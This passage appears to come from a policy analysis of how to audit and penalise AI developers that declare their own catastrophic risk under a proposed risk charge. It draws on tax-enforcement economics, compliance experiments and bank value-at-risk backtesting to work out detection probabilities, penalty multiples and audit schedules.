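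| Chance of detection in one year | Payment needed with one chance | Chance of detection over six years | Payment needed with six chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800 million | 74% | $217 million |
| 10% | $1.6 billion | 47% | $341 million |
| 5% | $3.2 billion | 26% | $604 million |
| 1% | $16 billion | 5.9% | $2.7 billion |

These payments exclude interest, which matters more as the look-back period grows. The table also assumes that each year's chance of detection is independent of the others, which may not be true. If the developer destroyed the only record of a bad test result, the second audit will fail for the same reason as the first. If half of all understatements never leave provable evidence, no number of audits can raise the detection probability above 50%, so the multiple can never safely fall below 2. New evidence gives a later audit a better chance, for instance when an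 employee leaves and talks, or when an outside laboratory reproduces the dangerous capability.

Look-back also changes a developer's incentives in later years. After six years of declaring 0.2%, the developer in the example has avoided $960 million in charges, and an audit that reaches back that far could recover all of it, with penalties. To avoid an audit, the developer may start to file honestly if auditors mainly look for suspicious current declarations. But if a jump from 0.2% to 1% would itself prompt an audit, it may feel safer repeating the false figure. A lower penalty for developers that come forward unprompted, as in HMRC's scale, would make it easier for the developer to admit its earlier false declarations.

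### Becker's case for rare audits

The deterrence condition fixes only the product of the detection probability and the penalty multiple. A 50% chance of paying double deters a risk-neutral developer as well as a 1% chance of paying a hundredfold, and the second option needs far fewer auditors. The economist Gary Becker made this argument for law enforcement in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money between parties. If offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by pushing the probability of conviction towards zero and raising the punishment to compensate. Rablen quotes economists' nickname for this policy, "hang 'em with probability zero". The case is stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because a rare, severe penalty deters them more than a frequent, mild one. Becker thought this might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century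 English law combined harsh punishments with little policing.

The argument is weaker for a risk charge because there are so few developers to audit. If an in-depth audit costs $5 million, auditing twelve developers every year would cost $60 million. If each developer owed $200 million a year, the charge would raise $2.4 billion, and the audits would cost 2.5% of that.

Penalties are also limited by what a firm can pay. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the usual formula, in which the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If that fine exceeds the offender's wealth, the state can collect only that wealth, and deterrence falls short. A developer with $3 billion in assets cannot pay the $3.2 billion fine that a 5% detection probability requires, so the probability must be at least 5.3%, even if the authority is willing to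 take everything the company owns. Its owners lose nothing more once the company is bankrupt, so they may treat a fine of $16 billion like one of $3 billion. A catastrophe would use up the same assets, so penalties due afterwards would deter even less.

AI developers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders and may be below the wealth of most offenders. The authority could respond by auditing the poorest developers most often, because fines can deter them least, although they may not be the most dangerous.

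Honest mistakes are another reason to keep penalties moderate. McCubbin (2004), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review written at the US Treasury, relays an argument by Louis Kaplow that high fines add little deterrence when underreporting is inadvertent, but still expose people to large losses. It may then be better to spend more on detection and reduce the penalties. This concern is especially important for AI risk because the estimates are so uncertain. If the penalty were 100 times the unpaid charge, a disagreement over a tenth of a percentage point, worth $20 million in charges, would lead to a bill of $2 billion. A developer that saw even a 2% chance of wrongly receiving that bill would face an expected loss of $40 million, so it would rather declare an extra tenth of a point and pay the $20 million. If the penalty were 5 times the unpaid charge, the expected loss would be only $2 million,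 and the developer would do better to file its best estimate.

Courts may also refuse to impose a penalty they find excessive. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries might not convict if punishments were very high. McCubbin describes work by James Andreoni that formalises the idea. In this work, jurors need more certainty before they impose a harsher sentence, so raising the penalty lowers the conviction rate. In a later study of crime, Andreoni found that this drop entirely offset the direct deterrent effect of higher penalties. For a risk charge, suppose the authority audits a quarter of developers a year and succeeds in 80% of cases when the multiple is 5. The product of these three numbers is 1. If the authority raised the multiple to 20 and its success rate fell to 20%, the product would still be 1, and trials would take longer.

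Developers would resist as well. McCubbin notes that higher penalties make taxpayers defend themselves more vigorously and require the tax office to take more care. Higher penalties also make concealment more worthwhile. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, model a contest between a taxpayer trying to conceal income and an agency trying to detect it. In their model, changing the fine does not change tax revenue.

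Finally, the public expects a penalty to fit the offence. Rablen cites a survey in which people ranked tax evasion as only slightly more serious than stealing a bicycle, and he assumes a tax authority can hardly change the fine rate. People might well judge a lie about catastrophic risk more harshly. A legislature would still struggle to defend fining a company $16 billion for avoiding $160 million, especially if the dispute was over how to combine three forecasts.

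Economists disagree about whether to aim for full deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that an authority that counts its own costs should tolerate some violations, because the last few are expensive to prevent and do little net harm. Stranlund favours full compliance in most cases, because an authority that achieves it spends nothing on imposing penalties and doesn't need to know each firm's costs. For a risk charge, Stranlund's position looks better. Tolerating some violations would save few audits, and each false declaration deprives the authority of information it needs for other purposes. A sensible starting point would be a thorough yearly audit of every large developer, with a penalty multiple of perhaps 3 to 5 for deliberate understatement. If the audits caught and proved a third of such cases, a multiple of 3 would just meet the condition, and 5 would leave a margin.

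### Why a dishonest developer may still reduce risk

So far the developer has chosen only what to declare, but it also chooses how much to spend on making its models safer, and the charge is supposed to influence that choice. It may do so even if the developer lies about its risk. Jon Harford showed in 1978 that a charge can still influence a polluting firm in the same position, and Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, extended the result.

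Let a be the actual risk, and assume for now that the evidence tracks it, so that it equals the supported estimate. Let C(a) be the cost of holding risk down to a, which rises as a falls. Let u be the understatement, so the developer declares a − u. Let G(u) be the expected payment if the authority may detect the understatement, which depends only on its size. The developer's total cost is:

C(a) + H × (a − u) + G(u)

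This separates into two parts that have nothing to do with each other:

[C(a) + H × a] + [G(u) − H × u]

The developer minimises the first part by reducing risk until the cost of removing a little more risk equals the charge rate, H. It minimises the second by increasing the understatement until the expected payment on a little more understatement also equals H. Audits and penalties appear only in the second part, so they change the declaration but not the actual risk.

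Suppose the safeguard costs $15 million and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, which saves an honest developer $20 million a year. The dishonest developer can buy it too and lower its declaration from 0.2% to 0.1%. It still understates its risk by 0.8 points, so its expected penalty stays the same and it also saves $20 million. It would lose this incentive to buy the safeguard only if it could declare 0.2% whatever its actual risk, and a wider gap raised neither its chance of detection nor its penalty.

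We can see how enforcement changes the declaration by considering a penalty that rises with the size of the understatement. Under one such penalty, a detected developer pays the back charge plus a surcharge of $500 million times the square of the understatement in percentage points. For an understatement of 0.8 points, the surcharge is $320 million and the total payment is $480 million, three times the back charge.

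| Detection probability | Most profitable understatement | Declared risk | Yearly charge paid | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 points | 0.2% | $40 million | 1% |
| 40% | 0.3 points | 0.7% | $140 million | 1% |

Doubling the detection probability raises the yearly charge by $100 million without making the models safer. It also does not eliminate understatement, because this surcharge is almost zero for small understatements. To deter those, the authority needs a surcharge that is substantial from the first dollar.

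Sandmo also finds that if every firm faces the same charge rate, every firm reduces pollution up to the same marginal cost, even when some cheat more than others or disagree about the chance of an inspection. The reductions therefore happen where they are cheapest. He found the same for risk-averse firms, although they report more honestly. If the result carried over in full to AI, poor enforcement would cost the treasury money without making catastrophe more likely.

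The lesson from tax compliance cannot carry over in full, because the charge is based on the supported estimate, which a developer can also lower by skipping a worrying test. The authority therefore needs to make tests compulsory even when penalties are large enough to deter misreporting.

### When enforcement changes the risk itself

Harford's result also depends on the developer declaring some risk. A declaration of zero cannot go any lower, so reducing actual risk then lowers only the expected penalty, not the charge. Suppose the multiple is 5 for any understatement and the detection probability is 10%. Their product is 0.5, so the developer declares zero. Removing a tenth of a point of risk now saves an expected $10 million, so the developer turns down the $15 million safeguard. If the detection probability rises to 16%, the developer still declares zero, but the expected saving rises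 to $16 million and it buys the safeguard.

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo describe how a polluting firm responds as audits become more likely. With no audits, it pollutes freely and reports nothing. As the probability of an audit rises, it first cuts its pollution while still reporting nothing. Once its pollution has fallen to the level an honest taxpayer would choose, a higher probability makes it report some of its pollution, and eventually all of it. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo think the case of zero reports may be the most relevant one, though Harford had dismissed it on the grounds that no sensible government would set penalties so low that it collected no tax.

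This view comes from asking how an agency with a limited budget should target its audits if it cares only about pollution. It should start with the firms that are easiest to monitor and those that gain least from polluting, because each audit reduces pollution most there. Unless the budget is very large, the agency's best plan is never to spend enough on any firm to make it report honestly. Some firms then meet the pollution target, but every firm reports zero pollution and pays no tax voluntarily.

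An AI authority that copied this plan might reduce risk but learn very little, because it would receive twelve declarations of zero. Those would be useless for counting permits, pricing insurance or deciding which models need attention. The authority's legal objectives should therefore include accurate declarations as well as lower risk. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo also assume that the agency already knows how hard each firm is to audit, which an AI authority would have to find out.

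A high charge can push developers to declare zero risk. Harford found that a heavier fine for pollution reduces pollution but tends to increase underreporting. In the example with the rising surcharge, if the authority doubled the assessed harm to $40 billion but left the surcharge unchanged, the most profitable understatement at a 20% detection probability would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 points. That is more than the developer's entire risk, so the developer would declare zero. Doubling the surcharge as well would keep the most profitable understatement at 0.8 points.

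The separation also fails when the chance of detection depends on something other than the size of the understatement. Harford credits a colleague, Martin, with showing this for the case where detection depends on the share of pollution a firm hides. The developer in the running example hides 80% of its risk. If it cuts its actual risk to 0.9% and declares 0.1%, it hides 89%. If auditors selected declarations by the share of risk hidden, the developer would be more likely to be caught after becoming safer, which would weaken its incentive to reduce risk.

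Penalties based on ratios, like those for misvalued estates, can also punish developers for reducing risk. If a developer declares a risk of 0.5% when its evidence supports 1%, the declared figure is half the correct one, and the estate rule would add 20% to the missing charge. If the developer reduced its risk to 0.8% and declared 0.3%, the understatement would still be 0.5 percentage points, but the declared figure would be 37.5% of the correct one and the penalty would double to 40%. Penalties based on an absolute measure, such as percentage points or dollars of charge avoided, do not have this effect.

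Detection can also strengthen the incentive to reduce risk. Sandmo gives the example of dead fish floating ashore, which would bring inspectors to a polluting factory whatever its reports said. Near misses could similarly prompt audits of AI developers. If they do, and riskier models cause more visible incidents, a dishonest developer has an extra reason to make its models safer. But it has as much reason to hide incidents, so the authority would also need reports from customers and outside researchers.

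The separation fails most seriously when declarations determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Suppose any developer that declares more than 0.5% must install safeguards that cost $300 million and reduce its risk from 1% to 0.4%. The authority might want them even at that price, because its $20 billion figure excludes the worst outcomes. The developer would not install them voluntarily, since they would lower its charge by only $120 million. If it declares honestly, it pays $300 million for the safeguards and $80 million in charges on the remaining risk, whereas if it declares 0.2%, it pays only $40 million in charges and its risk stays at 1%.

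Enforcement now determines how dangerous the models are. A false declaration saves the developer $340 million, so if the chance of detection is 20%, the developer must expect to pay $1.7 billion if caught. That is more than twice the $800 million needed to deter evasion of the charge alone. If the penalty were based only on the unpaid charge, the developer would still gain by lying and would not install the safeguards.

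## Check the model against how taxpayers respond to audits

The deterrence condition predicts far more cheating than tax authorities find. Suppose a tax office audits 1% of personal returns, which is more than the IRS does, and every audit finds all undeclared income. Even with the 75% US fraud penalty, the detection probability times the penalty multiple is only 0.0175, but deterrence requires 1. A risk-neutral taxpayer would declare nothing. Yet Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

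An AI authority could manage with fewer audits and milder penalties if people are more honest than the model assumes, but not if they pay their taxes for reasons that don't apply to AI developers. The possible reasons economists have studied include the reports that employers and banks send to the tax office, exaggerated fear of audits, and social norms.

### Income that someone else reports

Under third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer tells the tax office what the taxpayer received. Employers report wages and usually withhold the tax, and banks report interest. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez point out that the audit rate is then a poor measure of the chance of detection, because the tax office can match these reports to every return and find any discrepancy without an audit. A wage earner's chance of detection is close to 100%, so even the 20% negligence penalty deters a risk-neutral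 person.

The IRS's figures fit this explanation. Misreporting rises steeply as outside reports become scarcer.

| Type of income | Outside reporting | Share misreported | Tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | Substantial, with tax withheld | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar income | Substantial, no withholding | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole proprietors' profits, farm income, rents and similar income | Little or none | 55% | $179 billion |

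Partnership income, capital gains and other income with partial reporting account for another $71 billion. The percentages come from 2014–2016 returns, and the dollar amounts are projections that assume people's behaviour has not changed since.

Comparing types of income could mislead, because people who run a business may differ from employees in their attitude to tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, addressed this problem with an experiment on more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a good deal on income that people reported themselves. Most Danes comply because most Danish income is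 hard to hide. Past audits and threatening letters both raised self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties.

Results on wage earners are therefore the least useful for a risk charge, because no outsider has a probability to compare with the developer's declaration. Outside testers and customers could report test scores and incidents, which would help expose false factual claims, but the developer would still judge for itself what the facts imply. It is more like a sole proprietor who keeps the only set of books. If the developer in the running example misreported at the sole proprietors' rate of 55%, it would declare 0.45% and pay $90 million instead of $200 million.

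Even sole proprietors are more honest than the model predicts. They report almost half of their income, although they could expect to get away with reporting none. This may be partly because a business that declares no income looks suspicious, so the chance of an audit rises with the amount hidden. A large AI developer that declared zero risk would also look suspicious.

### Exaggerated fear and social norms

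Some taxpayers may comply because they think audits are more common or more thorough than they are. This mistake would have to be very large to deter a risk-neutral person by itself, since even with the 75% fraud penalty, deterrence requires a 57% chance of detection. The Danish letters, some of which promised an audit and others a 50% chance of one, are evidence against such a belief, because people who already expected to be caught would have had little reason to change their returns. Many taxpayers may still overestimate the risk enough to hide less.

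In laboratory experiments, people's estimates of audit risk seem to shift with recent experience. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013) notes in a review of earlier work that subjects tend to evade more immediately after an audit, possibly because they misjudge the chance of another. An AI authority could hardly rely on filers overestimating their risk of being caught, because its dozen filers would know how often it audits and could hire its former staff. It should therefore base penalties on the detection probability it actually achieves.

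Evidence on social norms comes mainly from an experiment that the Minnesota Department of Revenue ran in 1995 with about 47,000 taxpayers. The strategies it tested included two letters with messages about tax compliance. Coleman (1996) reported a modest effect from one of the letters in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, but a separate academic analysis found that appeals to social norms and fairness had no effect. Either result is weak evidence about honesty itself, because a letter can fail to change anyone's behaviour when the honest people were already honest.

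Honesty could matter at an AI developer, where many employees contribute to the declaration and some would refuse to help falsify it. But reluctance to lie offers less protection when the truth is a matter of judgement. A taxpayer who leaves out $20,000 in cash knows that the money exists, whereas a manager who would rather declare a risk of 0.2% than 1% can choose forecasters who find the lower figure plausible and sincerely believe them.

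### Certain audits and well-advised taxpayers

The Minnesota experiment also directly tested audit threats, and the results are more troubling for a risk charge. The department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers before they filed, warning that it would "closely examine" their returns. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with a control group that received no letter. Relative to the control group, people on low and middle incomes paid more tax than the year before, and the effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as the self-employed. But among people with high incomes, reported tax fell sharply relative to the control group.

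An earlier version, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), suggested that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. A wage earner might expect an auditor to find the right figure and impose it, but someone with complicated finances and a good adviser might expect to bargain, and so start with a low figure. A very low figure normally risks attracting an audit, but that risk is no deterrent once the audit is certain.

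Suppose the developer in the running example expects its auditors to argue for 1% and then settle halfway between that and its declaration, without a penalty. If it declares 0.2%, it settles at 0.6% and pays $120 million. It saves $80 million even though the audit was certain and the auditors were right. In the deterrence condition, the detection probability is 1 but the penalty multiple is only 0.5, because the developer repays $80 million of the $160 million it avoided. Declaring zero would save it even more, because the settlement would then be 0.5%.

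The size of the fall is uncertain because the high earners were only some of the 1,724 people who received letters, and high incomes vary a good deal from year to year. The bargaining explanation is also an interpretation the researchers reached after seeing the result, but it fits the behaviour of large companies. *Check Your Attitude* (Judd, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) studies public companies that openly disagree with the tax authorities in their financial filings, or announce that they will litigate if an audit does not resolve an issue.

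A yearly audit of every large developer otherwise looks like the best policy, but it would put the whole industry in the position of Minnesota's high earners. The authority would need rules against settling on a figure between its own and the developer's. Without them, developers would mostly learn from frequent audits to declare a lower figure as an opening bid. The authority could settle disputes about the evidence, but it should then charge the full amount on whatever understatement the parties agree existed and add the penalty that matches the developer's conduct.

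### How long the effect of an audit lasts

Researchers can also follow taxpayers after an audit to see whether they report more honestly. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited people reported higher tax liabilities for five years after the audit, but only if it had found errors. The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. Advani and colleagues attribute this to what the tax office learns from the audit. Once it knows the size of someone's pension, for example, it can notice a much lower figure the next year, but one year's business profit is a poor guide to the next year's.

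*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) studied taxpayers whom the IRS audited at random from 2006 to 2009. Their tax payments rose substantially in the following years, but the effect soon faded for income that no third party reported. People with volatile incomes quickly returned to their old behaviour, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less than others.

All of this suggests that an audit would affect AI developers only briefly. Their risk estimates are volatile, nobody else reports them, and their advisers are as sophisticated as any. An auditor might establish that the evidence supports a risk estimate of 1% for this year's models. If the developer declares 0.3% next year for a new model with new safeguards, the old finding cannot show whether the drop is genuine. The audit's effect would probably last about as long as the model, which is a strong argument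 for repeating the audit with each major release or at least every year.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues are more optimistic about auditing wealthy taxpayers. They combined the IRS's cost accounts with its records of individual audits, and used random audits to measure how much more tax people paid in later years. This additional tax was at least three times the revenue from the audit itself, and the ratio was fairly similar for rich and poor. An extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than $12 in total, compared with $5 for people below the median.

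Most of the $12 comes from later payments. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), who co-wrote the study with two others, report that a dollar of audit spending initially raised $2.17 on average, and $3.20 for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. If later payments add three times that amount, $3.20 becomes $12.80. Advani and colleagues found a smaller effect in Britain, where changed reporting accounted for 60–65% of audit revenue, so later payments were 1.5 to 1.9 times what the audit raised directly. On both estimates, an authority that counts only the money its auditors recover will audit too little.

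The American result conflicts somewhat with the finding that sophisticated taxpayers respond less, though people can have high incomes without complicated finances. Neither study establishes how a corporation with a tax department would behave. An AI authority also needs the lasting effect less if it audits everyone every year, because there are no unaudited years in which an earlier audit could deter misreporting. The direct return alone would justify the cost, since a $5 million audit that recovered the $160 million in the running example would return $32 for each dollar spent.

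These returns come from face-to-face audits and may not carry over to cheaper ones. The average face-to-face IRS audit costs $6,418, while an audit by letter costs $564, according to a review by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). They attribute a shift towards letters partly to tight budgets and partly to automation, and note that most earlier studies of random audits covered face-to-face audits. An AI authority under similar pressure might replace visits with a questionnaire, but those studies would not be evidence that the questionnaire would work.

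### When a failed audit makes matters worse

Taxpayers also learn from an audit how much auditors can detect. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Participants complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one, and the most compliant participants reacted most strongly. Laboratory stakes are small, but an AI developer would have a much better chance to learn than the participants did, because the same auditors would return each year.

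Suppose a developer thinks its auditors are equally likely to be good, catching 80% of hidden results, or poor, catching 20%. It puts the chance of detection at 50%, so a penalty multiple of 2.5 deters it comfortably. The auditors then overlook a bad test result that one of the developer's teams had left out by mistake. Poor auditors would miss it four times as often as good ones, so the developer now thinks its auditors are 80% likely to be poor. Its estimate of the detection probability falls to 32%. Multiplied by 2.5, that gives 0.8, which is below the 1 needed to deter understating.

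The authority can slow this learning by changing its methods from year to year and not disclosing which records it examined. It cannot prevent the learning entirely, because a developer always knows what it left out and whether anyone noticed. A few deep audits may therefore deter misreporting better than many shallow ones, even when both find the same total amount, because developers learn what auditors miss from each shallow audit that fails.

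### Corporations after an audit

There is less evidence on corporations than on individuals, but a developer is much more like a corporate taxpayer than a Danish employee. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, combined IRS data with companies' financial statements to track their tax aggressiveness, which is roughly how hard a company works to reduce its tax bill. After an audit, corporations gradually became more aggressive for a few years, then sharply less aggressive.

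DeBacker and colleagues show that the pattern is consistent with companies acting strategically and revising their estimates of audit risk. A company that has just been audited may reasonably expect a few years without another audit, take more risks during them, and become more cautious as the next audit approaches. The IRS does not choose corporations to audit at random, so something else about the selected companies could have contributed to the pattern. Aggressive tax planning is also often legal. But an AI developer could use the same strategy.

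If an authority audits each developer every fourth year and examines only the current declaration, a developer that knows the schedule can declare 0.2% for three years, save $480 million, and declare 1% in the fourth. Its chance of detection in the dishonest years is zero, even though a 25% audit rate and a penalty multiple of 5 appear to more than satisfy the deterrence condition if audits always succeed. The authority could fix this by also examining the previous three years' declarations at each audit, or by auditing every year.

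*Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits* examines tax records for every firm in Chile. Audited firms reported more sales and more taxable income, but the effect was concentrated among the smallest firms and lasted no more than a year. The tax authority did not choose these firms at random, although records over several years helped the researchers allow for that. Larger firms may have responded little because they were already compliant, or because they learned nothing new about the risk from an audit. If the second explanation is right, an authority should expect each audit of a large developer to correct the audited declaration and not much else.

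For large companies, the IRS also relies on compulsory disclosure. Since the 2004 tax year, corporations with at least $10 million in assets have had to file a schedule that reconciles the income in their accounts with that on their tax return. *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) studies how companies respond to this and other size-based rules. A similar rule for AI would require developers to reconcile the risk they declare with their internal figures. Any exemption for small developers would need a rule on related companies, so that a large developer could not split itself up to qualify.

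### What random audits miss

Most knowledge about tax evasion comes from audits, so it depends on what auditors can detect. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of random IRS audits with evidence from enforcement campaigns that exposed hidden income by other means. The random audits had largely missed evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Including this evasion raised the estimated unreported income of the top 1% by half for 2006–2013. A December 2025 version of the paper (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) maintains the conclusion about random audits.

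Official figures for corporations are weaker still. The IRS projects that corporations pay 87% of their income tax voluntarily and on time, compared with 80% for individuals, and that large corporations underreported $25 billion in tax for 2022. The IRS warns that its projections do not fully represent corporate noncompliance because it lacks data, so they are weak evidence that big companies are fairly honest. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, and the 2022 estimate was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

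Estimates of deliberate cheating are especially uncertain. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, estimates annual losses at between $116 billion and $304 billion. The agency had to simulate the fraud that nobody detected. If the uncertainty is that large for a tax with millions of filers and decades of audits, an AI authority with twelve filers should not expect to measure its success rate precisely.

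An AI authority should at least not assume that its auditors find every understatement. If top earners' unreported income is 1.5 times what audits suggest, audits miss a third of it. Suppose the authority believes that it detects and proves a third of understatements, and so sets a penalty multiple of 3. If its estimate leaves out the same proportion of hidden cases, the true detection probability is 22%. Multiplied by 3, that gives only 0.67 rather than 1, and the authority would need a multiple of 4.5 to deter a developer that knew the real odds.

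## Learn from banks and health insurers that declare their own risk

Tax research is about firms that declare income, but evidence about firms that declare risk comes from banking and health insurance. Large banks can hold less capital if they report less trading risk, so they have an incentive to understate it, as an AI developer would under a risk charge. American health insurers have an incentive to overstate risk because they receive larger payments when they report sicker members. They are still a useful comparison because their regulator has spent more than fifteen years trying to recover overpayments through audits.

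### How supervisors test a bank's risk figure

A bank's value-at-risk is a loss that it expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in a hundred. Banks calculate the figure with their own models, which a supervisor must first approve. The figure determines how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Capital is shareholders' money, which can absorb losses without the bank defaulting on its debts. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper.

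The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, set out the rule in 1996. In its basic form:

required capital = multiplier × ten-day value-at-risk at the 99% level

To catch banks that report too little risk, supervisors compare each day's trading result with the one-day risk figure the bank reported beforehand. This check is called backtesting, and a day when the loss exceeds the reported figure is an exception. An accurate model should produce exceptions on about 1% of days, or two or three in a year of about 250 trading days. The fifth exception in a year raises the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement.

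| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.0 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.4 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.5 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.0 | 33% |

Suppose a bank's losses exceed its reported figure on 5% of days instead of 1%, the same fivefold gap as in the running example. If the days are independent, the bank has a better than 99% chance of at least five exceptions within a year. An AI developer that understated its yearly risk fivefold would almost certainly have no catastrophe that year, so no outcome would count against it.

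Even for banks, a year of results can't reliably reveal small understatements of risk. A bank whose losses exceed its declared value-at-risk on 2% of days still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, and a bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving it through bad luck. Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how large losses could be on the worst days. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on the trades of one employee known as the London Whale.

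### Banks understate risk when capital is scarce

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used backtesting results to find out when banks under-report risk. Their data covered 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter each) from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on an average of 0.63 days a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 of these exceptions, which looks like honest reporting.

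The average hides large changes over time. From 2002 to 2006 the banks had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, so they were reporting more risk than their results justified. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009 they had 1.52, nearly two and a half times the expected number. An AI authority that judged declarations by their average accuracy over a decade could miss a similar pattern.

Volatile markets explain some of the crisis exceptions, but Begley and colleagues also linked them to each bank's finances. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, over twice the average. They controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. Greater risk-taking by weak banks can't explain the result on its own, because a riskier bank should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses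 should still exceed that figure on 1% of days.

A bank that is short of capital gains most from understating its risk because new capital is expensive for it. By the time supervisors have counted enough exceptions to penalize the bank, it may be able to raise capital more cheaply. Suppose an understatement lets a bank hold $100 million less capital for a year in which capital costs 20%, saving it $20 million. If the penalty is to hold an extra $100 million the next year, when capital costs 10%, the bank pays only $10 million, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught.

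The link between low capital and exceptions was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's share price had done badly, and when the financial system was under stress. Begley and colleagues conclude that banks' risk figures become "least informative precisely when they matter the most".

AI developers may well behave similarly when they are running out of cash or trying to raise money. An authority should therefore check declarations filed in those periods most closely, even those from developers with good records. It should also charge interest on unpaid amounts at the developer's borrowing rate when it filed. A rate based on the developer's finances years later, after a successful share sale, could be much too low.

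### Telling strategy from bad models

Exceptions could also come from honest mistakes. The banks that lost capital in the crisis may have had more exceptions because they also had the worst models. Begley and colleagues think this unlikely because such large, sophisticated banks update their models often. They also tested this explanation by comparing banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones.

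A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring a higher multiplier and closer supervision. A bank with five already faces many of those consequences, so another exception does it less harm. In the table, the fifth exception adds 0.4 to the multiplier and the sixth adds only 0.1. Banks just above the five-exception line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, although the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply at that point. The link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger just above the line.

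This is good evidence of strategy but not proof, because banks that enter the yellow zone may revise their models hastily and make them worse. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, studied model revisions at 19 banks from 2002 to 2016 and found that penalties made banks slightly more likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. The new models performed worse in backtests.

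Either way, penalties with large steps are risky. A step strongly deters the violation that triggers it, but firms that have already triggered it have less to lose from another violation. If an AI authority doubled its penalty at a developer's third offence and left it there, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid the third offence and a weaker one to avoid the fourth. A surcharge on each dollar of charge avoided does not create this drop in deterrence.

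Begley and colleagues also looked at how banks lowered their figures. Reported value-at-risk should rise after markets have been volatile, but it rose less at banks with little capital. This suggests that those banks chose convenient assumptions about volatility. Each assumption might have been defensible by itself, much as an AI developer could defend using the median of three forecasts instead of the mean.

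An AI authority could not wait for enough data to detect such choices statistically, because twelve developers filing once a year would take 41 years to produce 497 declarations. It could instead require any developer that changed its method to calculate the risk with both the old and new methods for a year and explain the difference. Auditors could then start with suspicious changes, such as a new method that cut the declared risk from 1% to 0.2% just before a fundraising round.

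### Why the bank penalty is weak

The higher multiplier cannot deter large understatements by itself. Suppose a bank with a true value-at-risk of $100 million reports $70 million. An honest report would require $300 million of capital. The false report requires $210 million at first and $280 million at the maximum multiplier, which is still $20 million less than the honest report would require. In general, a bank that keeps understating its risk by more than 25% holds less capital than an honest bank, even in the red zone.

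If its losses followed a normal distribution, this bank would have about 13 exceptions a year, so supervisors would surely notice. The deterrent would then have to come from their power to order changes to the model or withdraw approval of it. An AI authority would need similar powers, because a penalty that only adjusts next year's charge can leave a developer better off for having lied.

Sizova similarly concludes that the existing penalties give banks only weak incentives to improve their models and encourage underreporting, because the penalties are set as if banks were more risk-averse than they are. When the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions.

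In Sizova's own model, a supervisor sets the capital requirement and the penalty together, and a bank that reported less risk pays a larger penalty if its investment fails. We can apply the same idea to AI. Let T(r) be the penalty after a catastrophe for a developer that declared a risk of r. With a supported estimate s and an assessed harm H, a risk-neutral developer expects to pay:

r × H + s × T(r)

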